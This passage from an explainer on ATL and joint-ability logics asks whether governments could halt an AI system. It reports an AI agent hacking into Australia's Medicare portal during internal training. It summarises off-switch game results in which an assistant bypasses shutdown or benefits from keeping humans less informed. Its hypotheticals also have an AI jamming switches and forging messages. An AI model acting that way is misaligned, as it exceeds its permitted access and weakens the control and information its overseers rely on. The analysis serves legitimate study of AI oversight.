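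In standard ATL, a coalition can eventually reach φ if it can force the next state to be one from which it can eventually reach φ. The example violates this law, and objective ability also violates it, even for agents with memory. Suppose the AI secretly chooses the wiring in the first round and a wrong press is fatal. One of the switches will work whichever wiring it chooses, so the governments will then have the objective ability to halt the system. But at the start they have no uniform strategy that ensures a halt, because the AI may choose the wiring for which their first joint press is wrong. So on the objective reading, "people will be able to halt this system tomorrow" can be true even if people will have to guess which switch to press.

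### Knowing that a strategy exists

In the hidden-switch variant, the governments know that some strategy halts the system in the next round, since one does under either wiring. But there is no strategy of which they know that it does. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- Knowing that a strategy exists: for every state that C considers possible, there is a joint uniform strategy that ensures φ from that state.
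- Knowing of a strategy that it works: there is a joint uniform strategy that ensures φ from every state that C considers possible.

Putting an ordinary knowledge operator in front of an objective ability expresses only the weaker claim, that the coalition knows some successful strategy exists, because a different strategy may work in each state the coalition considers possible. The subjective reading expresses the stronger claim, that the coalition knows which strategy works, but it builds this knowledge into ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, so a formula cannot treat ability and knowledge separately.

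Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* keeps them separate by evaluating formulas in sets of states. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ holds in a set of states if C has one joint strategy that ensures φ from all of them. The operator for "constructive" knowledge evaluates the formula after it in the whole set of states that the knower considers possible. In the hidden-switch variant, "the governments know that they can halt the system in the next round" is therefore true if "know" means ordinary knowledge and false if it means constructive knowledge. The resulting logic is strictly more expressive than most earlier proposals, and model checking is no more complex.

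With separate operators, the agent who knows the strategy need not belong to the coalition that carries it out. An engineer who installed the switches may know a strategy for the governments without being able to press them. The governments would then only need the engineer to tell them what to do.

Even constructive knowledge is idealised, because it requires that one strategy work from every state the knower considers possible, but not that anyone has found it. Finding one can be very hard, and for coalitions with perfect memory and imperfect information, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a strategy exists.

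### Whose knowledge counts?

"Every state that C considers possible" is ambiguous when the members of C know different things. There are three common readings:

- Pooled knowledge, usually called distributed knowledge: the group considers a state possible only if every member does.
- Everybody knows: the group considers a state possible if at least one member does.
- Common knowledge: the group considers a state possible if one member does, or if one member thinks that another might, and so on through any number of steps.

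Each reading adds possible states to the one before it, so the strategy has to work from more starting points. The table applies them to the claim that the governments can halt the system in the next round, in four situations where switch 1 is in fact the one that works:

| | Neither knows the wiring | Only g1 knows it | Both know it, but neither knows that the other does | They read the wiring diagram together |
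|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective ability | true | true | true | true |
| Pooled knowledge | false | true | true | true |
| Everybody knows | false | false | true | true |
| Common knowledge | false | false | false | true |

In the third situation, each government has the wiring diagram but thinks the other may not. The plan "press the working switch if you have the diagram, and press switch 1 if you don't" works from every state that either government considers possible, so the claim is true on the "everybody knows" reading. It is false on the common knowledge reading, because g1 thinks g2 may have no diagram, and a g2 without one would think that switch 2 might be the one that works. An uninformed g2 has no choice that is right both when switch 1 works and when switch 2 does.

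When only g1 knows the wiring, the governments can still halt the system within two rounds without exchanging information. g1 presses the switch that works in both rounds, while g2 tries switch 1 and then switch 2. This is safe even if both governments pressing the wrong switch together would be fatal, because g1 never presses it.

In *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015) use a shell game to argue that a coalition's ability should depend on its members' pooled knowledge. A shuffler hides a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where the ball goes but cannot choose a shell, and the other chooses a shell without having seen where the ball went. Neither can be sure of winning alone, but together they can if the first tells the second where the ball is. If the coalition's knowledge is defined as what everybody in it knows, or as common knowledge, they lack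 this ability even as a coalition.

Those two readings also violate the law that a coalition never loses an ability by gaining members. In another version of the game, the guesser who sees the ball also chooses the shell, and so can win alone. If the other guesser joins, who has seen nothing and has nothing to do, the coalition no longer counts as able to win, because one of its members does not know where the ball is. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by letting every member's strategy depend on what the whole coalition knows. They prove that this law and the law that disjoint coalitions can combine their powers then both hold.

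Their agents also remember their own moves but do not see anyone else's, so pooling what they know can produce knowledge that no member had. Suppose both governments press switch 1 and the system keeps running. Neither can conclude that switch 2 is the one that works, because the other government may not have pressed switch 1. Once they tell each other their moves, both know that switch 2 must be the one that works.

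Common knowledge may be impossible. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) studies a game in which one agent acts without any information about the state, while the other sees the state perfectly but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. It shows that the two can never have common knowledge of the current state. A definition of control that required common knowledge would exclude every group that divides watching and acting in this way.

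For a coalition the size of humanity, "everybody knows" is too strict, because one uninformed person makes the claim false. Pooled knowledge is too generous, because it includes anything that anyone knows. It suits a small team in one room, whose members can tell each other what they know before they act. For larger groups, the modeller can represent communication as moves, as Bulling and colleagues do with Frank's question to Charlie. Whether the formula is true then depends on who can tell whom, how long it takes, and whether anyone outside the coalition can interfere.

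### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not find out until September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The agency could have closed the portal at any time, but did not know it had a reason to.

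Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending hacks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. |
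| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no sign of continuing access. But the vulnerability went unrepaired for 12 weeks before anyone at the agency read about it.

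From 12 August onwards, the situation resembles the shell game. OpenAI knew about the breach, and Services Australia had the power to close the portal. On the pooled reading, the two together could have dealt with the vulnerability from that date, but on the "everybody knows" reading they could do so only from September. During the four weeks in between, the ability they had on the pooled reading depended on a message OpenAI had not yet sent.

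Before August, pooling knowledge would not have helped much, because neither organisation had noticed the breach. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says it acted during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the run, but its staff discovered the breach only in a later review. Australia's security agencies did not detect it either, and the government has asked an inquiry to find out why.

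Information also moved slowly inside the government. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email, according to Information Age. Modeling "the Australian government" as a single agent means assuming that every office knows what any one office knows.

### An AI that knows more than its overseers

In these examples, ignorance limits what people can do with the controls they have. It can also affect whether an AI leaves those controls alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a game between a human and an AI assistant. Both receive the same payoff, so they want the same thing, but they have different information. The assistant can act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either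 lets it act or switches it off.

The game generalises the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In that earlier game, the human knows everything the AI knows, and an AI that serves a rational human never has a reason to avoid shutdown. The AI can have such a reason when each side has private information.

In the main example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has these payoffs:

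| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human switches it off on version 1.0, where the expected payoff from running the code is −1, and lets it run the code on version 2.0, where the expected payoff is +2. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human can infer from the waiting that the code is modern, and allows it to run only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can achieve without communicating. In this example, requiring the assistant to always wait lowers their average payoff by 3/4.

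If the assistant can tell the human which kind of code it has, the conflict disappears. The human runs the code only when it is compatible, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant can wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that some optimal plan has the assistant always wait if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate all of it. They also prove that if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, some optimal plan has it never wait.

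Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. The human can then block type B code on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination, and the average rises to 4/3. This plan is worthwhile only because the human can tell version 1.0 from version 1.1. The human does not have to infer anything from the waiting,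 since blocking the code on version 1.0 and allowing it on the other two is also the best choice on average over both types.

Other obvious remedies can backfire too. Giving the assistant less information can make it wait less, and so can letting it send more messages, if it still cannot communicate everything it knows. In one construction, adding one possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information or communication never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve if the human draws inferences from the assistant's behaviour. If the human does not, giving them more information can lower the payoff, and the assistant may then have an incentive to keep them less informed.

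These results concern an AI's incentives in a game with a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In ATL terms, the human has no strategy in this game that ensures shutdown, because the assistant can always act without waiting. By the stated payoff, the human gains when the assistant does so. But Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. If it leaves out something important, the human cannot stop an assistant that has decided not to ask.

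## Can the members settle on the same strategy?

In the original two-switch example, the governments can know everything about the system and still fail to halt it. Both governments want a halt, and each knows that the other does too. Two joint strategies would work, "both press 1" and "both press 2", but they are incompatible. If the governments have never agreed on a switch, g1 may press switch 1 while g2 presses switch 2, and the system keeps running.

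The formula ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩X halted is still true, because it requires only that a working joint strategy exist. Requiring the governments to know the state doesn't change this. They have common knowledge that the system is running and that "both press 1" would halt it, so they count as able even under the strictest reading of group knowledge.

If two governments each toss a coin to choose a switch, they match half the time. If ten governments must all press the same switch, only 2 of the 1,024 combinations work, so each attempt has a 1 in 512 chance of success. If a mismatch does no harm, they can try again. Two governments then have a 1023/1024 chance of halting the system within ten rounds. Ten governments have a chance of about 2%, and they need 512 rounds on average.

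Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007), raise this as an objection to coalition logic and to ATEL, an extension of ATL with knowledge operators. They argue that it is enough for a joint strategy to exist only if the members can communicate freely and agree on one. Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017), makes the same point about ATL itself, whose semantics seems to assume that each member of a coalition knows what the others intend to do. In terms Hawke borrows from the economist John Harsanyi, ATL treats every coalition as if it were playing a vocal game, in which the players can communicate at will, rather than a tacit game, in which they can't communicate reliably.

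### Three ways for two generals to fail

Lack of information can disable a coalition in several ways. Hawke distinguishes them with three versions of the coordinated-attack problem, in which two generals want to take a fortress.

- In the first version, they win if they attack at the same time. They have common knowledge of this and of their shared goal, but they have no agreed time and no way to communicate.
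- In the second, they can communicate perfectly, but they win only if they attack during the changing of the guard, and neither knows when that is.
- In the third, they can also communicate, but one general wrongly believes that her own army could win alone and that the other army would only get in the way.

The generals cannot guarantee a victory in any of the three versions. The second resembles the hidden-switch variant, where the governments don't know which switch works, and requiring uniform strategies handles it. The third concerns mistakes about the game itself. Only the first is purely a coordination problem. The generals in it lack only knowledge of each other's choice, so more facts about the fortress would not help them.

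To isolate this problem, Hawke assumes that the members know the game and its current state, and that each treats the coalition's goal as its own. (Governments that would rather not cooperate raise a separate difficulty.) The members choose an action that guarantees the goal if one is available, and never choose an action that guarantees failure. All of this is common knowledge among them.

### What joint ability requires

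Joint ability is the stronger notion on which members can reach the goal without being told which joint strategy the others will follow. Hawke writes it with round brackets, ((C))φ, and defines it for a single round and two players. As the AI's moves have no effect in the two-switch example, the definition applies directly to the two governments. They must first have joint ability in the ordinary sense of ATL, meaning that some pair of actions works. The rest of the test has two steps:

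1. Discard any action that would fail whatever the partner did.
2. Check whether either member now has an action that succeeds with everything the partner has left.

In the two-switch example, the first step discards waiting, since the system can't halt if either government waits. Each government then has two actions left, "press 1" and "press 2", and neither guarantees a halt, because the partner may press the other switch. The governments therefore lack joint ability.

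Coalition logic cannot express this condition, as Hawke proves, but strategy logic can, because it can compare one strategy with another. The following formula is built from the standard semantics and has no published source:

∃x ∀y [(∃x′ ∀z (g1,x′)(g2,y)(a,z) X halted) → ∀z (g1,x)(g2,y)(a,z) X halted]

The formula means that g1 has a strategy x that halts the system when combined with any strategy y of g2 for which some strategy of g1 would halt it. The governments have joint ability if ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩X halted is true and either this formula or its counterpart for g2 is true.

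The definition that Ghaderi and colleagues propose rules out more strategies. Each member of the coalition starts with all its strategies and compares them, given what it believes about the world and about the strategies the others have kept. It discards a strategy if another one succeeds in every case where the first would, and in at least one case where the first would fail. Once all the members have done this, they have fewer possibilities to guard against, so they compare their remaining strategies again, and repeat this until nobody can discard anything. The coalition has joint ability if every combination of the remaining strategies reaches the goal. Agents outside the coalition, such as an AI, keep all their strategies, so the members have to succeed whatever those agents do.

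Game theorists know this procedure as the iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. Hawke gives a game in which it makes a difference. Two players each choose one of three actions, here named after colours:

| | Second chooses red | Second chooses green | Second chooses blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses red | fail | succeed | succeed |
| First chooses green | succeed | succeed | fail |
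| First chooses blue | succeed | fail | fail |

Each action could succeed but none is certain to, so the players lack joint ability under Hawke's main definition. But blue succeeds only with red, whereas green succeeds with both red and green, so both players discard blue. Green then succeeds with either remaining action and red does not, so they discard red too. Both choose green and succeed. They don't need to communicate, but each has to rely on the other to discard blue.

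In *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities under Strategy Commitments* (2020), Liu, Xiong and colleagues turn this procedure into an extension of ATL called JAADL. One of its operators carries out a single round of elimination for a given coalition and goal, and another carries out as many rounds as possible. A formula can therefore state how many rounds of reasoning the members need. In the game with the colours, they have joint ability after two rounds but not after one. Liu and colleagues also prove that a coalition has joint ability exactly when, after all the eliminations, some member has a strategy that succeeds whichever remaining strategies everyone else uses.

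Elimination can also remove every strategy if there are infinitely many. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first agent's strategy number j succeeds only with the second agent's strategies j and j + 1. It is as if one government picked a day to cut the power and the other had to send in a team on that day or the next, with no last day. The second government discards day 1 because day 2 succeeds in more cases. The first then discards day 1 for the same reason, the second discards day 2, and so on until neither has any day left. Liu and colleagues therefore count a coalition as able only if it still has a working joint strategy at the end.

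Joint ability can be a strict test. Suppose the two governments have unlimited rounds to halt the system but can see only whether it is running. A strategy is then a sequence of presses and waits. The governments discard every sequence that includes a wait, because pressing would do at least as well. Two of the remaining sequences fail together only if they are exact opposites, such as "always press 1" and "always press 2". Because such pairs exist, the governments lack joint ability, even though tossing coins would almost certainly halt the system within a few rounds. A probability is therefore more informative here, as it is with jamming.

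### When fewer switches give more control

Now suppose an engineer disconnects switch 2 and tells both governments. Neither pressing that switch nor waiting can halt the system, so each government discards both actions and presses switch 1. They now have joint ability, which they lacked when both switches worked, even though the engineer only removed one way to halt the system.

The change does not affect which ATL formulas are true. With one switch or two, the governments together can ensure either outcome in the next round, and each alone can only keep the system running. Hawke uses two games with this structure to prove that coalition logic cannot express joint ability. No formula of coalition logic distinguishes the two games, and no ATL formula does either, because ATL builds long-run abilities from abilities over one round.

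Adding a member can also solve the problem. Suppose a third government joins, and the system halts if at least two of the three press the same switch. Waiting succeeds only if the other two match. Pressing switch 1 succeeds in those cases and in others, so all three discard waiting. Each then presses one of the two switches, so at least two governments must match. The governments therefore have joint ability in the sense of Ghaderi and colleagues, and they don't need to agree on a switch. This example also has no published source.

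| Arrangement | ATL: can halt in the next round | Joint ability (Hawke) | Joint ability (Ghaderi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two governments, two switches | true | false | false |
| Two governments, one switch | true | true | true |
| Three governments, two switches, any two matching presses | true | false | true |

The last entry in Hawke's column uses Hawke's tentative extension to more than two players. The extension discards an action only if no winning combination includes it, so it does not discard waiting, which succeeds when the other two governments match.

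Disconnecting a switch makes the governments worse off if the AI can interfere. In the jamming variant, where the AI blocks one switch in every round, governments with two switches and a shared secret coin have a one-half chance of succeeding in each round. With only one switch, they never succeed, because the AI can block it every time. It is safer to keep both switches and agree in advance how to choose between them.

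New options can either help or harm coordination. *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities of Structured Strategies with Bounded Complexity* (Jin, Liu and Xiong, 2025) shows this for agents who follow sets of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", where the total length of the conditions is limited. In its example, two squirrels must each collect an acorn, and on an open grid they can split the acorns in two incompatible ways. On one map with a wall, longer rules let one squirrel detour to a third acorn. This route works whichever acorn the other squirrel takes, so the longer rules create joint ability. On a second map, short rules leave only one way to divide the acorns, and longer rules add another, which destroys the squirrels' joint ability. A more capable institution may also have more plans to choose from, and therefore more ways for its members to choose plans that don't fit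 together.

### The robots and the carriage

For the two robots that push a carriage in opposite directions, joint ability depends on where the carriage is. The carriage moves only if exactly one robot pushes. Liu, Liang and Liu, in *Epistemic JAADL* (2023), ask whether the robots can have it in position 1 at the next step. These combinations of moves achieve that:

| Carriage starts in | Both push | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes | Both wait |
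|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| Position 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Position 2 | no | no | yes | no |

From position 0, robot 1 must push and robot 2 must wait. Each robot's other move is useless, so both discard it and they have joint ability. At position 1, the carriage only has to stay where it is, yet they lack joint ability. It stays if both push or both wait, so each robot needs to know what the other is doing, as in the choice between two switches.

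Epistemic JAADL also allows agents to have false beliefs. The robots then discard strategies based on where they believe the carriage is, and each must follow a uniform strategy. Suppose the carriage is in position 0, but robot 1 believes it is in position 2 and robot 2 believes it is in position 1.

| What the robots believe | Robot 1 keeps | Robot 2 keeps | Joint ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know it is in position 0 | push | wait | yes |
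| Robot 1 believes position 2, robot 2 believes position 1 | wait | push, wait | no |

With these beliefs, robot 1 discards the only move that could have worked, so no choice by robot 2 can bring the carriage to position 1. The robots lose this ability because of the mistake, even though accurate information would have made coordination easy. Similarly, if governments disagree about which switches are connected, disconnecting one may not help them.

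### Why abilities no longer add up

Two laws that hold for ordinary ability in ATL fail for joint ability, and both matter for arguments about humanity.

The first is that a coalition that can ensure a specific outcome can also ensure any weaker one. The two-switch example breaks this law if each halt is labelled with the switch that caused it. The governments have joint ability for "the system halts by switch 1", because this goal in effect includes a plan: pressing switch 2 and waiting are both useless. They lack joint ability for "the system halts", although every halt by switch 1 is a halt, because they then have to choose between two plans. Hawke uses a game with this structure as a counterexample to the law, as do Liu and colleagues. In the same way, people might be able to carry out a particular treaty on AI without being able to "keep AI under control" when nobody has said how.

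Under the second law, if g1 can ensure one thing and a separate group g2 can ensure another, then in ATL they can together ensure both. Suppose copies of an AI system run in two data centres, north and south, and each government has one team, which can shut down either centre. Then g1 can ensure that the northern copy halts, and g2 can ensure that the southern one does. But if they can't communicate, both may send their teams north, so they lack joint ability to halt both copies, even though two divisions of the work would succeed. Hawke's counterexample has the same structure. Adding up what regulators, companies and armies could each do therefore doesn't establish what they could do together, unless something settles who does what.

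A coalition can also lose joint ability by gaining members. In ATL, gaining members never removes an ability. The same law holds in Hawke's two-player logic, and in JAADL if the members discard strategies only once, but Liu and colleagues note that it can fail after several rounds of elimination. A group of people may therefore have joint ability to achieve φ when humanity as a whole does not, even though ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ follows from the ATL claim about the smaller group.

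### Messages and their meanings

Defenders of ATL can reply that people can usually talk to each other. If the governments settle on a switch before they need one, ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩X halted describes their situation well. The modeller can either assume this agreement or represent the communication as moves in the model. *Strategy Logic with Communicative Actions* (2024), which Wang cites, takes the second approach, judging by its title. In *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance point out that when one agent tells another the value of some fact, the message works much like looking at that fact, except that the recipient, not the sender, learns the value.

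Adding a message to the model does not by itself produce an agreement. Suppose g1 can send "1" or "2" to g2 one round before they press. If the governments have no shared language, g1 could send "1" and then press either switch, and g2 could respond to "1" by pressing either switch. Each way of using the message works if both governments adopt it, so they now have to coordinate on what the messages mean instead of on which switch to press.

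Ghaderi and colleagues give an example in which an action serves as a signal without any prior convention. Agent P knows whether a certain fact is true. Agent Q doesn't, but knows that P does. P acts first, in Q's sight, and each of them either performs an action A or does something else. Their goal is for P alone to perform A if the fact is true, and for Q alone to perform it if the fact is false. They can achieve this because P has only one correct move in each case, so Q can do the opposite of what P does.

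If P may do anything, the goal is easier, but Q still has to perform A if and only if the fact is false. P could perform A to indicate either that the fact is true or that it is false. Under the stricter goal, Q could tell which one P meant, but now Q can't. P and Q therefore lack joint ability unless Q already knows the fact.

Engineers can design the switches so that a signal has a fixed meaning. If g1 presses first and its switch stays down where g2 can see it, g2 only has to press the same one. Waiting doesn't help g1, and copying works whichever switch g1 chooses, so the governments have joint ability with both switches connected. A message would work as well if g1 had to press the switch named in it. In the model, this means removing g1's option to announce one switch and press the other.

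A large coalition may communicate within groups but not between them. Hawke suggests an operator that lists the groups whose members can talk to each other. If the list contains one group with everyone in it, the operator expresses ability as in ATL. If every member forms a separate group, it expresses joint ability without communication. Other lists represent partial communication. Suppose ten governments must all press the same one of two switches, and each group chooses at random. Five pairs succeed once in 16 attempts, compared with once in 512 for ten governments acting separately. Two blocs of five succeed half the time, the same rate as two governments that don't communicate.

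### Conventions, focal points and institutions

A convention can replace a message if everyone knows it and expects the others to follow it. "Always use switch 1" is enough for any number of governments. In a traffic example from Liu and colleagues, two cars drive towards each other on a four-lane road, and each chooses a lane at every step. They lack joint ability to avoid a crash, because whichever lanes one car chooses, the other could choose the same ones. If a rule keeps the first car out of lane 4, the second is safe there, and the two have joint ability.

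In JAADL, the goal includes the rule by requiring that no crash happens as long as the first car has kept out of lane 4. The formula does not cover what happens after a violation. For the governments, the corresponding goal is "the system halts and nobody ever presses switch 2", so any strategy that uses switch 2 fails. A claim of control that depends on a convention should state the convention, because the claim may be false without it.

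Jin and colleagues give two algorithms that search for a rule of this kind. One tries every rule up to a given length. The other looks for an "incoordination core", which is a pair of strategies for one agent, neither better than the other in the sense used for elimination. It adds a rule that forbids part of one of these strategies, and repeats this until the agents have joint ability, no working joint strategy is left, or the rule has become too long. In the example of the squirrels on the open grid, it forbids one squirrel to set out east, which leaves only one way to share the acorns. Both algorithms can take time exponential in the permitted length of the rule. They only find the rule, so someone still has to publish it.

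People without an explicit convention may still coordinate on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Switch 1 might stand out because it comes first. If each of two governments independently presses it with probability 90%, they match 82% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. The chance that all match falls as the group grows, to about 35% for ten such governments. For a 99% chance that all ten press switch 1, each must press it with a probability of about 99.9%.

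Hawke deliberately sets focal points aside, so the model has to represent them another way, for example as probabilities or as a restriction on the strategies that people consider. Experiments give some idea of how well people coordinate without talking. In *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) had pairs play a game for 30 rounds. In each round, both players decided simultaneously whether to press a button. Both received a large bonus if exactly one of them pressed it, although the one who did also took points from the other. Each player had a colour, and a coloured die rolled before each round could serve as a signal. The players could tacitly agree to press when the die showed their own colour, to press when it showed their partner's, or to ignore the die and take turns.

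The researchers compared several models of how people made these decisions. In the most accurate model for the first experiment, which had 118 players after exclusions, players watch their partner's past choices to work out which tacit agreement the partner is following. This model reproduced 67.0% of choices, against 61.5% for the next best, a model of simple learning from rewards. But it was the best fit for at most 36 of the 118 players, which suggests that some people coordinate this way and many do not. Players also had a conflict of interest that the two governments lack, and they played 30 rounds with feedback, while governments facing an emergency may get only one round.

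Even if the governments can try again after seeing each other's choices, they may still fail to coordinate. Suppose they press different switches. If both keep their choice or both change, they mismatch again. One must stay and the other change, so they now have to agree on who does which. The rule "g2 follows g1" would solve this, but only if they already share it.

Institutions can assign such roles in advance. In an example from Ghaderi and colleagues, agents P and Q take turns and have four steps to open a safe by pressing the right button on lock A and then on lock B. A wrong press sets off an alarm. Each agent can also use a step to read the combination of a lock. If P may use only lock A and Q only lock B, they have joint ability whatever they know at the start. P reads the first combination, Q reads the second, and they press their buttons in turn, without needing to see each other's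 actions.

If both agents may use both locks and neither sees what the other does, they no longer necessarily have the joint ability to open the safe. One might know both combinations and try to open the safe alone, while the other, unaware of this, carries out its own part and spoils the attempt. Extra knowledge and permissions make the team less reliable here because they give it more than one plan. Giving two agencies separate responsibilities can therefore be useful even when either could do the whole job.

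An institution can also choose the plan when the need arises. Ghaderi and colleagues mention an earlier logic by Jamroga and van der Hoek that has operators for coalitions whose plan comes from a third party. In the two-switch example, a secretariat could announce a number for both governments to press. The model would need an extra agent for the secretariat, a way for its announcements to reach the governments, and a rule that they follow it. Both governments must also recognise the same secretariat. If g1 and g2 follow different bodies that announce different numbers, the system keeps running.

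### When messages may not arrive

Unreliable messages can make success very likely without producing common knowledge. Suppose the governments' convention is to press switch 1, but g1 has discovered that switch 1 is broken. It sends g2 the message "press 2" three times and presses switch 2 itself. If each message independently has a 10% chance of getting lost, at least one arrives with probability 99.9%, in which case the governments halt the system. But g1 doesn't know that a message arrived. If g2 confirms it, g2 doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and the sender of each further confirmation has the same doubt.

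This doubt rules out a guarantee when a lone press is dangerous. Suppose the system escapes if only one government presses, so neither will press unless it is certain that the other will. Imagine a plan that never leads to a lone press but sometimes leads to a joint one. Take a run in which both governments press, and consider the last message that arrives before they do. If that message had been lost, its sender would have noticed no difference and would still have pressed. The recipient must then press too, since the plan never leads to a lone press. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on back to the first. The governments would therefore press even if every message were lost, so the plan can't have depended on the messages. This is the standard argument about the coordinated attack problem, on which Hawke refers readers to work by Fagin, Halpern and Moses.

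If messages are lost at random, the governments can improve their chances by repeating them, but an AI that controls the network can block every copy. The governments can then guarantee a halt only with a plan that works when no message arrives, so they must either agree on it beforehand or be able to work it out separately. The AI might also forge messages. If g1 follows the convention and presses switch 1 while the AI sends "press 2" to g2, g2 does worse by trusting the message than by ignoring it.

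## Could people carry the strategy out, and would they?

Suppose two governments know which switch works and have agreed on a plan for halting an AI system. The plan may still be too demanding for their staff to follow, or one government may prefer to break it. ATL represents neither possibility. Its strategies can be arbitrarily complicated and take no effort to carry out, and its formulas don't include anyone's preferences. Anyone who thinks, as Chin and colleagues do, that control includes reliably achieving goals needs to add something to ATL.

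### Strategies short enough to follow

A strategy is in effect a table with one row for every situation. A control room with 30 on-off indicators has about a billion possible displays, and a strategy may assign a move to each without any pattern. No operator could learn such a table, though a computer could follow it.

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, count only strategies that a person could understand, memorise and carry out. They have in mind systems like a railway ticket machine, which is useless if most passengers can't follow the plan needed to buy the right ticket.

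A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. In every state, the agent follows the first rule that applies. The last rule always applies, so the agent never runs out of instructions. For the ticket machine, the list might be:

1. If you have no ticket and have not selected one, select.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, idle.

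The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions. The conditions here are ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected (five symbols), ¬ticket ∧ selected (four) and "true" (one), so the size is 10. The order of the rules can reduce the size. Rule 2 is used only when rule 1 doesn't apply, so its condition can be shortened to ¬ticket, and the size falls to 8.

The logic NatATL adds a size limit k to the ATL operator:

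The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^(≤k)φ is true at a state q if and only if the group C has a joint natural strategy of total size at most k such that φ holds on every run that can occur from q when the members of C follow it.

A true NatATL formula stays true when the limit on strategy complexity is removed, but a formula that is true without the limit may be false with it. Jamroga and colleagues suggest grading a game by the smallest complexity limit k with which the player can win, and the same number could measure how hard an AI system is to control.

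Here is an example with no published source. In the first round, an AI system sets two lights, A and B. In the second, a government gets its only chance to halt the AI. Switch 1 works if the lights match, and switch 2 works if they differ. The government can use these rules:

1. If A and B are both on, press switch 1.
2. If A is on, press switch 2.
3. If B is on, press switch 2.
4. Otherwise, press switch 1.

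The size is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ⟨⟨g⟩⟩^(≤6)F halted is true. With a limit of 1, the formula is false, because following a single rule means always pressing the same switch.

Suppose an engineer adds a third light that comes on whenever A and B match. The strategy "If the third light is on, press switch 1; otherwise, press switch 2" has size 2. In this logic, then, a better display makes people more able to halt the AI, even though the switches are the same. The measure also depends on which propositions the modeller includes. If a model includes a convenient proposition that no operator can observe, control will look easier than it is.

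### Plans that cost something

People may lack the resources to follow even a short list of rules. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) extends NatATL so that each action uses a set amount of a resource, drawn from a budget b that nobody can refill. In its case study, a drone has to carry an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it. Moving right uses 3 units of battery and ascending uses 2, so the drone needs at least 5 units to do each once, however simple its rules are.

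A fixed budget matters most for claims about lasting control. If watching an AI system costs something in every round, any fixed budget runs out, so "people can keep the system safe forever" is false unless keeping it safe eventually costs nothing. This logic leaves out the new money that real regulators get every year, which makes their control depend on whoever provides it.

The extension also lets propositions be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. The value of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the two values, and the value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ. The value of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ is the highest minimum value of φ that C can guarantee. If the best strategy within people's limits keeps "safe" at 0.8 or above at every moment of every run, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe has the value 0.8, which is a guaranteed degree of safety rather than a probability.

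### Letting a language model propose the plan

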